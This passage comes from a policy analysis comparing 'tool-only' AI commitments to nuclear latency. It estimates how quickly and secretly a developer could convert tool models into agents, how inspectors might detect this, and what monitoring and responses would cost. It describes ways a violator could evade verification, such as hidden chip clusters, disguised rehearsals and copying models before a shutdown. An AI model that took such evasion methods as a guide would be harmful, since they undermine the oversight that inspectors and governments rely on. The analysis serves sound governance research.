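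An untested agent is also unreliable, for the reasons that made testing the least certain step in the conversion estimate. If 50 people spent a year on trials before the ten-day conversion, the work to be concealed would grow from 500 person-days to 18,750. At the same invented leak rate, the chance of keeping it secret would fall from 99.5 to 83 per cent. The risk of a leak would be much higher, but still small compared with that of the four-year weapons programme.

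Larger trials would be harder to conceal. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100 chips. No known technique could find every cluster of that size in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and checking them at scale takes far more computing. A developer could probably try a new scaffold around a finished model on very few chips. Rehearsing the long training run for a frontier agent would occupy thousands of chips for days or weeks and would be much harder to keep secret.

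Scher thinks data centres unknown to inspectors are the most difficult problem in verifying a research ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that public information identifies the companies that own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. According to the paper, a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would probably be difficult to conceal, but it may be possible.

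A violator could also combine hidden sites with declared ones. The Washington Institute describes how Iran could enrich uranium part of the way at a known plant and finish at a smaller secret one. Scher similarly expects AI violators to run forbidden experiments on a small secret cluster and the main training on a large declared one. A hedger that did this would lose some of the benefit of being open, because inspectors who found the secret cluster would have evidence of a violation before any conversion began.

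A developer might not need secret trials. It may have built agents before it made its promise, although what it learned then would slowly go out of date. The rule might also permit trials for safety. Scher suggests that governments could limit how good models are at AI research and check this with tests, which would probably include further training to draw out a model's full ability. Running such tests on a tool model would mean building a rough agent and learning how well it worked. If the developer ran them itself, it could rehearse part of the conversion openly and with permission.

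### Traces of intent

Scher expects forbidden research to leave a paper trail because researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments. Iran's archive is an extreme case. Israel took about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files, which Israeli officials thought was only a fifth of the total. The material included plans for managing the whole programme, which showed Iran's purpose much more clearly than its equipment had.

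Israel obtained the archive 15 years after the halt, soon enough to inform later negotiations, but evidence about an AI conversion would have to arrive within weeks. A ten-day conversion would also leave fewer documents than a four-year programme. The most useful ones would probably date from before the decision, when staff were planning the trials and working out which chips to move from other jobs.

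Staff could raise the alarm sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, points out that people involved in a secret violation may be worried about the danger. This seems especially likely at a tool-only company, where some employees may have joined because of its promise to build only tools. Someone would still have to believe them, and a company that used agent-like tools every day could say the staff had misunderstood.

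Staff records would help an inspector less. Israeli officials told Arnold and colleagues that about 70 per cent of Project AMAD's staff had moved to a later defence organisation under the same leader, which suggested that Iran had kept its weapon expertise together. An AI company would keep the same team together to build tool models, so an inspector could infer nothing from finding the team intact.

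There may also be fewer potential witnesses. Scher writes that once AI systems can do most AI research, a secret project will need computing power but hardly any human experts. A tool-only developer would at first need people to run the code its models wrote. Once the first rough agent worked, it could take over much of that labour, and fewer people would need to know about the later stages.

### After the agent works

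A developer that had converted would have to admit it or keep hiding it. If it sold the agent, everyone would know. If it used the agent privately, for example to speed up its own research, it would have to keep the secret for as long as it used the agent. If 500 employees worked with the agent for 90 days, that would be 45,000 person-days, far more than the conversion itself required, and at the same leak rate the chance of keeping the secret would be only 64 per cent. A smaller group could keep the secret more easily but would probably get less out of the agent.

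The results might expose the developer even if nobody talked. Scher suggests that outside evaluators could test a developer's models for improvements that its declared research and computing don't explain. This fails if the developer never lets them see the improved model. It also can only show that something needs investigating, because nobody can predict very precisely how good a model will be from the research and computing that went into it. A sudden speedup in a company's research wouldn't prove that it had broken its promise either, because a better tool model could also have caused it.

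## Why hold the position, and what it risks

A developer that never intends to build an autonomous agent may still want to be able to build one quickly. It has promised to build only tools partly because its rivals promised the same, and it can't be sure they will keep their word. If a rival breaks out, a developer that already has the components could have a usable agent of its own within weeks.

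### Insurance, leverage and prestige

This kind of insurance can make an agreement easier to sign. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, thought that a country able to rearm quickly could more safely accept an arms agreement with loopholes, as Ford recounts in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010). Its rivals would also have less to gain by cheating. Fewer AI developers would probably sign an agreement if governments asked them to give up agents and every means of making them.

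A stock of parts can also give its holder bargaining power. In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia then had some reactors and a small reprocessing plant, according to Fuhrmann's chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. States also bargain this way with their friends. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) describes how West Germany bargained hard with the United States over what it would get for forgoing the bomb. A tool-only developer could similarly ask its government for public contracts or lighter regulation in return for keeping its promise, and a tool-only country could ask its allies for chips.

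A latent capability can serve as insurance even if nobody else knows about it, but it gives leverage only if others know and care. Fuhrmann thinks that in the early 1980s Belgium could plausibly have built a bomb before Argentina if both had tried. But other governments worried only about Argentina, because its programme was active while Belgium's reprocessing plant had stopped in 1974. A hedger that wants leverage therefore has a reason to keep using the parts of its capability where others can see them.

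Prestige is hard to separate from leverage. When the head of Argentina's atomic energy commission announced in November 1983 that the country had enriched uranium, he was presumably advertising an achievement as well as a capability. Prestige is useful to an AI company because researchers and investors probably prefer companies that could compete at the frontier.

### Latency that nobody planned

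A company can also end up in this position just by pleasing its customers. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that companies are under economic pressure to turn tools into agents. A tool's answer is useful only once a person reads it and acts on it, and people are slow and expensive, so a business that lets its software act will tend to beat one that doesn't. Gwern added that agents can also become better at answering questions, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to spend on a hard problem, so even a customer who only wants good answers may prefer an agent.

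*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes the same pressure on businesses that use AI. Those that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind, so AI's work grows from writing emails to supervising departments and managing supply chains, even if nobody wants to give up control.

The market has largely developed as Gwern predicted, since the leading developers now sell agents. A tool-only commitment would take agents off the market without reducing demand for them, so tool companies would presumably sell the most agent-like products it allowed.

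Suppose a company sells a tool that checks contracts. Its customers ask for a version that fetches missing annexes, then one that drafts emails to the other side's lawyers, then one that corrects a clause and repeats the checks. Each is a bounded job, and a lawyer approves every result. After three years the company has thousands of test tasks, a scaffold with forty permitted actions, and a model that is good at using those actions. Without planning to, the company has come as close to having an agent as a deliberate hedger would.

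Inspectors would have trouble telling this company from a hedger. States usually say they want nuclear technology for energy. Whitlark and Mehta checked this against the history of all 32 states they count as having been latent, and found that alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity predicted which states became latent, but energy needs generally did not. Only five of the 32 never had a weapons programme.

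An inspector could try a similar check on a company by comparing what it holds with what its customers buy. For example, five thousand practice tasks about running a business for a month would look odd at a firm that sells contract checks. But a careful hedger could pass this check by acquiring only parts that serve a paying customer.

The answer might not stay true for long either. An honest tool company becomes a hedger when its board decides to keep the option of building agents open, and that decision requires no change in its data centres.

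### What latency has done for states

Political scientists disagree about whether latency helps the states that have it. Fuhrmann (2024) argues that it can in *Influence Without Arms*, a talk on his book of the same name. He and his collaborators identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. According to Lodgaard's review of the book, 13 of the countries that never built a bomb could make fissile material only in laboratory quantities, and ten could make enough for at least one bomb.

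Fuhrmann describes three ways a state without a bomb can use the possibility of one. It can threaten to build a bomb, threaten to build one and use it, or leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one. An AI hedger could easily create this last kind of doubt, since a conversion that takes days and resembles ordinary work might already have happened. But a developer can't encourage that doubt while convincing inspectors that it is keeping its promise.

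Fuhrmann tested whether latency brings influence by studying pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010. He used their United Nations votes to measure how similar their foreign policies were, then used difference-in-differences to estimate how that similarity changed when one rival became able to make bomb material. If, for example, the similarity score rose from 50 to 56 in those pairs and from 50 to 51 in comparable pairs where neither rival gained the ability, the estimated effect would be 5 points, the difference between the two increases.

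When the latent state did not seem to be racing for a bomb, the rivals' policies became 8 to 12 per cent more similar for at least six years, but when it did, they became 10 to 32 per cent less similar. Fuhrmann also found that restrained latent states had fewer international crises, and that those allied with the United States eventually got more American troops. States that raced ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

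Fuhrmann points out a weakness in these figures. He classified programmes by what the state was doing, but its rivals react to what they think it is doing, and officials in the same government can disagree about that. He came to treat the statistics as secondary to his case studies. Votes at the United Nations are also a rather indirect measure of influence, since two rivals may begin to vote alike for reasons unrelated to uranium.

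Mehta and Whitlark were more pessimistic in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017). They compared measures of latency with military and bargaining outcomes and found that latent states attracted coercion without gaining the power to deter it. They expected latency to do Iran more harm than good. Fuhrmann replies that earlier studies, including one of his own, did not identify the conditions in which latency deters. If latency helps restrained states and hurts those that race, an average over both groups could easily show no benefit.

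A more ambitious use of latency is to extract concessions from a stronger state. In *Atomic Leverage* (2017), Tristan Volpe argued that there is a sweet spot for this between too little latency and too much. A state far from a bomb can't convincingly threaten to build one, while a state very close to one can't convincingly promise to stop. Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) develops the argument through the cases of Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, and places the limits of the sweet spot around the ability to produce fissile material.

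Fuhrmann and Volpe disagree most about states that are very close to having a bomb. Volpe thinks that once a state can make fissile material and turn it into a weapon, others see the weapon as inevitable. Fuhrmann thinks such a state can still reassure others, for example by joining and complying with treaties and avoiding work useful only for bombs. He also thinks latency offers little protection against a fast invasion unless the state is only days from having a bomb.

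A developer that could convert in days could easily make its threat believable, but it would struggle to convince others of its promise not to convert. It also couldn't use all the reassurances Fuhrmann suggests. A state can refrain from preparing a nuclear test site, which has no civilian use, but a developer's scaffolds, tasks and chips all have ordinary uses. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), Fuhrmann named Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as well placed to gain leverage, partly because hardly anyone believes they are racing for a bomb. A developer might likewise have to rely on its reputation.

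Openness seems to help latent states. Whitlark and Mehta report, from work with Eleonora Mattiacci later published as *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022), that the United States was more likely to offer cooperation to latent states with open programmes. They suggest that it may have been trying to win these states over before those states wanted a bomb. They also found no clear evidence that sanctions, diplomacy or force had made states give up latency, though this work was preliminary. If the same holds for AI, governments would find it easier to stop a developer from acquiring the position than to get it to give the position up.

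All of this evidence comes from states, which answer to no higher authority. A government could take over a company that tried to bargain with it. The nuclear findings therefore apply best to governments that can use AI companies.

### Europe's case for "AI latency"

A proposal unrelated to a ban already uses the phrase "AI latency". In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) worry that Europe will come to depend on American and Chinese AI and then lose access to it. They reject building everything in Europe, which by one estimate would cost $300 billion and take a decade. They also reject simply adopting foreign AI as fast as possible, because this would leave Europe with no fallback.

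Their alternative is the ability to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis. They expect that waiting for all of Europe to agree would fail, so they suggest a coalition of willing countries. Each would need a national centre of open-source AI expertise, which in France might be the company Mistral and in Britain an expanded AI Security Institute. The plan has five elements:

1. A permanent laboratory would distil, fine-tune and adapt leading open-weight models. (To distil a model is to train another, usually smaller, to imitate it.) Their example is Singapore's SEA-LION programme, which built on the open models LLaMA and Qwen.
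2. The coalition would invest in important datasets and in shared computers powerful enough for serious pretraining, all on its own soil.
3. It would train and retain people for every stage of the work, from preparing data to testing and deployment, and get the best of them working together.
4. Its governments would commit to buying some open-source software, and would practise switching between AI suppliers so that they could do it in an emergency.
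5. The members would agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions or the loss of a service that critical industries rely on. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all.

The proposal argues that this capacity would cover its costs in peacetime, because the same engineers would adapt models for European businesses. The fifth element is probably the hardest because, as the proposal warns, governments that can't agree on a trigger would leave the capacity unused when they needed it. The plan would work best if the coalition kept adapting new models, because a stored one would soon fall behind.

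Europe would be free to build the fallback model at any time, without breaking a promise or hiding its work. But if a tool-only treaty came into force later, the coalition would already have much of what a hedger needs, including a practised team and perhaps an agreed trigger. Other governments would have to weigh its good reason for acquiring these before demanding that it give them up.

### Could everyone's latency keep the peace?

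If several developers or states can convert quickly, each might hold back because the others would follow. In 1946, the US government's Acheson-Lilienthal report applied a similar idea to nuclear weapons. It proposed that an international authority run dangerous nuclear plants and spread them among countries. A government that seized the plants on its soil would then gain little, because others could seize theirs.

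The American writer Jonathan Schell developed this into a plan for disarmament in *The Abolition* (1984). Countries would destroy their nuclear weapons but keep a regulated ability to rebuild them, so that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". In 1997 the political scientist Michael Mazarr described "virtual nuclear arsenals", in which states would take their weapons apart but could rebuild a few dozen within days or weeks. Because no state would have a weapon ready to fire, an accident or a false alarm could not start a nuclear war in minutes.

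The equivalent for AI would be a treaty under which everyone keeps the parts but nobody assembles them into an agent. Suppose developer A starts assembling an agent on day 0, and developer B notices on day 10 and starts at once. If assembly takes five days, A has an agent on day 5 and B has one on day 15. If it takes 100 days, A has one on day 100 and B on day 110. A's lead is ten days in both cases because it depends on how quickly B notices and reacts.

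The slower conversion, however, gives B 90 days to protest, ask for sanctions or negotiate before A's agent exists. With the faster one, A's agent has been working for five days by the time B finds out, so B's most obvious response is to convert too. Short conversion times therefore make retaliation more certain, as Schell's and Mazarr's arguments require, but leave little time for milder responses.

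How much the ten days matter depends on what A does with them. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the possibility of autonomous AI research moving ten times as fast as research does today. At that rate, ten days would bring more progress than three months of ordinary work. A first rough agent would probably be much less productive.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy for half a century, thought a disarmed world would be more dangerous than one with some nuclear weapons. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he expected a dozen or more countries to keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" for rebuilding nuclear weapons, along with plans to attack each other's nuclear sites. In any serious crisis, each would have to assume that the others were about to start rebuilding. The first to finish a weapon could bomb its rivals' factories or demand that they surrender.

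Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, quoted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), describes how the railways and army reserves of 1914 made mobilisation hard and dangerous to stop once it had begun. Developers that could convert in days would be under similar pressure. Suppose B sees an unexplained training run at A's data centre. If B spends a week investigating and A really is converting, A's lead grows by a week. If B converts as a precaution and A was only training a better tool, B has broken the treaty needlessly and given A a reason to follow.

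Schelling's argument is strongest if whoever finishes first can keep the others from finishing. A single nuclear weapon might do this by destroying a rival's factories. A new AI agent might do it by hacking, but a rough early version probably couldn't, and a rival could keep copies of its models in many places. If the leader can't stop the others, they catch up, and everyone ends up with the agents they had promised not to build. This failure would be less frightening than the one Schelling had in mind. He also raised a better possibility, that nuclear rivals would quickly agree to rebuild small arsenals under inspection. A tool-only treaty could include a similar provision for ending the ban together.

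Another objection may be more damaging for AI. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, published on Ford's website, points out that the threat to rebuild works well only on states that want nuclear weapons to deter other nuclear weapons. A state that wants them for another purpose may go ahead even if its rivals will follow. Agents have many uses, so a company might be glad to have one even if all its competitors did too. If it had signed reluctantly, it might welcome everybody else converting. The threat should work better on those who signed because they thought agents were dangerous, but they are also the least likely to cheat.

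### Threats of sabotage

Governments could instead threaten to wreck a conversion. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival states will sabotage any AI project that seems about to give its owner dominance, and that knowing this should deter the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They describe attacks escalating from spying to secretly spoiling a training run, then openly hacking a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bombing it. They think such attacks would be hard to prevent, since building a huge data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and still wouldn't protect it from hackers or disloyal staff.

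They are writing about superintelligence, which they expect to require a large and conspicuous project. A frontier agent that takes months to train might be a similar target. A saboteur would have time to find and damage the training run, so the threat of sabotage could deter an open hedger from starting. The threat is much less useful against a rough agent made with a scaffold alone, because there is no training run to damage.

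A government that feared a fast conversion would therefore be tempted to attack while the developer was still keeping its promise. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which states seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear plants to keep it from getting a bomb. The 2025 strikes on Iran were a later attack on a state that had not built a bomb.

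Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that a state could attack the wrong target. They want states to agree on what would provoke each kind of attack, build large data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that states could make this distinction accurately and in time. The commentary notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025, after American intelligence had apparently given little warning. A government that knows it can miss such advances may attack on weak evidence, and a government that expects to be attacked may strike first.

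The distinction would be even harder to draw under a tool-only commitment, because an open hedger's data centre would look the same whether or not it planned to convert. A threat also deters only if its target believes that complying will keep it safe, as Fuhrmann stresses. If developers thought rivals would sabotage them merely for having the parts, they would have less reason to keep their promise and more reason to hide their models and chips.

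Secret sabotage avoids some of these problems but may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which makes sabotage easier to hide. The victim may never learn of the attack. If a conversion fails and the engineers can't find out why, they may blame their own code and try again.

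## Whether a violation can be found and answered in time

Sabotage, sanctions and a matching breakout all come too late if the violator's gains are already irreversible. Other governments have to notice the conversion, and then do something effective about it, while they can still undo those gains. In symbols:

D + ℓ < T

The detection delay, D, runs from the start of the conversion until others know about it. The response delay, ℓ, runs from then until their response takes effect. T is the time to decisive advantage.

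Conversion time, C, is only the first part of T. The agent then needs a further time, U, to do enough research, earn enough money or break into enough computers to put its owner out of reach, so T = C + U. Suppose conversion takes 10 days and the remaining work takes 90, making T 100 days. If inspectors notice the violation on day 40, and governments take 30 days to agree on a response and carry it out, they finish on day 70, 30 days before the agent does. If the remaining work takes only five days, T is 15 days, and inspectors notice the violation 25 days too late.

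Nuclear inspectors have been able to tolerate long detection delays because violations also took a long time to become decisive. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that an early IAEA system, designed mainly to check declared plants, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The weapons programmes behind them all ended or were discovered before they produced a bomb. A violation that became decisive within weeks would leave much less room for such mistakes.

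### Plan A

Nobody seems to have published a model of this timing problem for a tool-only commitment. The closest work is a test of Plan A, a proposal for slowing the development of superintelligence. The nonprofit AI Futures Project published the proposal in July 2026, and its *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan is written as a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

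In the story, the two countries make a deal in 2029. They tell each other where their AI chips are, and companies train models only in data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect. In 2035 they pause at about the level of the best human experts, and start again in 2040.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, the AI Futures Project expects the audit to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Inspectors could take years to find such a project and still be in time. But an open hedger would use the traced chips to convert, so its T could be far shorter.

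### How Gan's model works

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a model from economics to work out how long a pause like Plan A's could hold. In it, two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to stop improving their AI models, and each worries that the other will secretly continue.

If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, one might expect the follower to catch up in six months. In Gan's model it takes 12, because the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. In a simplified version where the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

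T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is how many times faster copying is than the follower's own research at the start. With δ = 0.1325 and u = 3.9, T is 12 months. The lead and the catch-up time are judgements from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and the time China would need to catch up at about a year.

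Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that this doubles research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating later can therefore catch up faster, even though the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed. Catching up takes 12 months if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause and 5.74 months if it starts two years later.

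A discovery is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond, so Gan defines the response window w as the catch-up time T minus the response delay ℓ. This window starts when the violation starts, while the response window defined earlier starts when someone discovers the violation. In the main example ℓ is zero, so w equals T and also falls from 12 months to 5.74.

Inspectors find a violation at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that they find it within the window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw).

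Gan then gives each outcome a value. A country gets 3.2 if it cheats and nobody finds out in time, 2.5 if both comply, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up racing. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

Rearranging gives m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. At the start of the pause, m must be at least 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation and would catch only 32 per cent of cheats in time. That is enough to deter a country that stands to gain 0.7 if its cheating succeeds and lose 1.5 if it fails.

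Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. Mutual compliance is worth 1.5 more than a race. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 for each finding a month, so each country will pay for at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556, findings a month.

| Month of the pause | w, in months | Findings needed per month | Within the ceiling of 0.0556? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
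| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The rate needed equals the ceiling when the window, w, is 6.89 months long. The window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. After that, the agreement costs more to police than it is worth to the parties, but Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement would fail from the start. A two-month delay in responding brings the end forward by eight months, to month 10.9. Gan also finds ways to make the agreement last longer. One is to require both countries to do the same safety research during the pause and check that they do, which makes compliance more valuable and moves the end to month 25.5.

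### The same formula with a window of ten days

Gan doesn't consider tool models, or windows measured in days. The following calculation is this report's own extension of the formula.

Suppose a developer converts and gains a decisive advantage in ten days, and others can respond instantly. Then w is a third of a month, and the rate needed is 0.383 / 0.333, or about 1.15 findings a month. This is roughly 21 times Gan's ceiling of 0.0556. At Gan's prices, each party would spend 31 on monitoring to protect a gain of 1.5.

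No real government responds instantly. The table shows what happens with other delays, and with violators that take longer to gain a decisive advantage.

| Time to decisive advantage | Response delay | w | Findings needed per month | Multiple of Gan's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | None | 10 days | 1.15 | 21 |
| 10 days | 7 days | 3 days | 3.83 | 69 |
| 10 days | 10 days or more | None | No rate is enough | – |
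| 100 days | 30 days | 70 days | 0.16 | 3 |
| 365 days | 30 days | 335 days | 0.03 | 0.6 |

In the third row, even an alarm in the first minute would come too late. A delay of ten days would be quick for an international body. *AI breakout time* (2026), a LessWrong post that applies the idea behind the Iran deal to an AI pause, calls for a margin of at least a year because human institutions are slow and many hold top-level meetings only once a year.

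These rates are also the minimum needed to make cheating unprofitable, and cheats would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government might reasonably want better odds. To hold cheats' chance of success to one in twenty, inspectors would need ln(20)/w findings a month, which is nine a month for the ten-day window. Even Gan's original 12-month window would require 0.25 a month, four and a half times the rate the parties would pay for.

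### How far to trust the result

The figure of 21 is the weakest part of the calculation. It depends on the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring, all of which Gan presents as illustrations, not estimates. At 1.15 findings a month, inspectors would take 26 days on average to find a violation, which sounds modest. Gan assumes that doubling the rate doubles the cost, but software that checked a data centre's chips every hour might cost little more than software that checked them every week. For the ten-day case to pass, the cost would have to fall from 27 to about 1.3. The result for slow responses is sturdier, because monitoring can't help, however little it costs, if responding takes longer than the violator needs to win.

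The ten-day figure is also doubtful. It is a plausible time for conversion to a usable agent, but treating it as the time to decisive advantage assumes that the agent provides that advantage on the day it first works. A rough agent that needs staff to check its results almost certainly wouldn't. The AI Futures Project's worked example allows 18 months, at full speed, to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outdoes top experts at virtually every mental task. A newly converted agent might not even have reached the first stage. Gan also quotes the group's published forecasts for the same stretch, which have medians of 9 to 18 months and give at least a one-in-ten chance of its taking 3.6 years or more. If T is a year or more, a tool-only agreement could pass Gan's test even with a month's delay in responding.

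Those forecasts start from today's computing power, but a long agreement would allow much more to build up. Tom Davidson calls this buildup "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040. The AI Futures Project accepts that spare computing power could make progress very fast if an agreement collapsed.

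A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take a fixed amount of time however many chips there are, which is also why training on long tasks can't speed up indefinitely. This objection is strong against a timeline of a single day but weaker against one of two or three months.

A tool-only commitment could shorten T in a way that Gan's pause doesn't. In the pause, both countries' models stay as they are and only the number of chips grows. Under a tool-only commitment, developers can keep improving their tool models, so a developer that turned its tool into an agent in the fifth year would get a much better agent than one that did so in the first. Its rivals' tools would have improved too, but a person would still need to act on their answers.

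The starting positions also differ. Gan's follower has to catch up before it benefits from cheating, whereas tool-only developers may have models of similar quality, so whoever converts first is immediately ahead. Gan considers this case separately. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. An agreement between equals could last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead equals 12 months of full-speed progress, but it could never start if a decisive lead equals only six months of such progress.

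It is therefore very important how large a lead must be to be decisive, and nobody knows. One of Gan's simulations suggests that being ahead for a while may not be enough. In it, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause, and the leader doesn't respond until the pause ends. The follower overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the final stage first, at month 39.6. Similarly, a developer with the world's only agent might lose its lead a few weeks later, once its rivals had converted too.

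### Responses agreed in advance

Governments that found a violation would have to confirm the finding, agree on what it meant, choose a response and carry it out. An agreement could save time by settling the response beforehand and putting the equipment in place.

Plan A takes this much further with what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would keep working only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the other. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop the messages and destroy the data centres. Stopping the messages might take minutes, which would reduce ℓ to almost nothing.

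Davidson doubts that this would work. The violator could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, or copy its new models elsewhere just before the attack. Davidson worries most that the other country wouldn't carry out the attack. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a country from attacking first. That fear would also discourage China from enforcing the deal, because China would know that if it destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's. A few days of hesitation could be enough for the violator to win. Davidson suggests letting very reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval, which would prevent the hesitation but also remove the last chance to notice a mistake.

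Milder threats can be hard to believe too. In Gan's model, the threatened response is to restart one's own programme. With the illustrative values this is credible, because a country's payoff is 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting while its rival advances. But if governments believed the model's estimate that a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather wait. Its threat would become credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research had made a race less dangerous. Under a tool-only commitment, the equivalent response would be to convert one's own tools into agents as well. A government that had signed because it thought agents might be catastrophic could find that very hard, even if its developers had all the parts ready.

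A temporary stoppage would be easier to carry out. For example, a treaty could require a data centre to shut down for 72 hours while inspectors looked into any unexplained training run. Nobody would have to prove a violation first, because an innocent developer would lose only three days' work.

Such a rule could also work despite some false alarms, which Gan's model leaves out. Inspectors who checked 200 data centres every day would make 73,000 checks a year, and if one check in 10,000 gave a false alarm, they would get about seven. Responding with three-day stoppages would be annoying, but less dangerous than destroying seven data centres, which could start a war.

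Governments would still have to decide how to respond if the inspectors found an agent. Replying to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of Plan A's authors said that, apart from open research and the threat of destruction, countries would have to "muddle through" case by case. During a stoppage, they could at least decide while the agent was switched off, unless the developer had already copied it to chips outside the system. This would be easy with a small agent, which can run on a handful of chips. With so little computing power, though, the developer would probably need much longer to gain a decisive advantage from the agent.

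## Rules that could lengthen the conversion, and how they would be checked

Governments could also gain time by limiting what a developer already has when it decides to convert. Under Gan's formula, doubling the response window halves the rate at which inspectors have to find violations. The earlier estimate of about 4 to 22 days for a usable agent and one to six months for a frontier agent assumes that a treaty bans finished agents but not their parts.

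A rule can lengthen a breakout only if its effects last after the developer stops obeying it. If a treaty forbids developers to let models send email, a developer that breaks the treaty can switch email on immediately. If the treaty had instead left the developer with a tenth of its chips, it would still have only a tenth when it broke the treaty, and a long training run would take about ten times as long. Rules on conduct, such as the email ban, can still make a secret conversion easier to notice, and they can stop a developer from doing part of the training early.

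Nobody seems to have compared such rules for a tool-only commitment, so the entries below are inferences from how developers build agents.

| Rule | Step it slows | Evidence of compliance | Useful work lost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on finished agents only | None | Logs of who approved each action | Agents themselves | Every part can be ready |
| Cap on post-training compute | Training, since less can happen early | Training code, data and chip records | Better reasoning and coding tools | Small runs fit under the cap |
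| Limits on environments and action data | Integration | Inventories, purchases, test results | Some safety testing | Public collections fit on a few disks |
| Limits on scaffolds | The first rough agent, by hours or days | Source code and samples of logs | Routine automation | Anyone can download one |
| Limits on credentials and permissions | Use of the agent outside the company | Records at banks, email and cloud companies | Automatic payments and bookings | Research on the owner's own machines |
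| Cap on total chips | Long training runs | Chip counts, power use, site visits | Customer service and most research | Rough agents need few chips |
| Cap on model strength | Every step, from a weaker start | Tests and records of deletion | The best answers | Hidden copies and open-weight models |

Credentials differ from the other parts because outsiders control many of them. A bank could refuse any payment that a person hasn't confirmed, and keep refusing even after a developer broke its promise. This would slow an agent that needed to earn money, but not one that wrote better training code for its owner. *Beyond Training* (2026) classifies twenty mechanisms for governing how people use models. It finds that commercial platforms already have many of the building blocks, but that coverage is thin for capable, uncooperative operators that run models on their own machines. These operators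 would include a developer in the middle of a breakout.

A limit on action data would have to cover old training records as well as tasks. During reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of practice attempts, or rollouts, which developers usually discard after each round. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats them as a second record of what the model learned. If a new model can learn from that record, as the title suggests, a company could delete its old agents, keep their rollouts and later use them to recover much of the skill.

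### Working backwards from a breakout time

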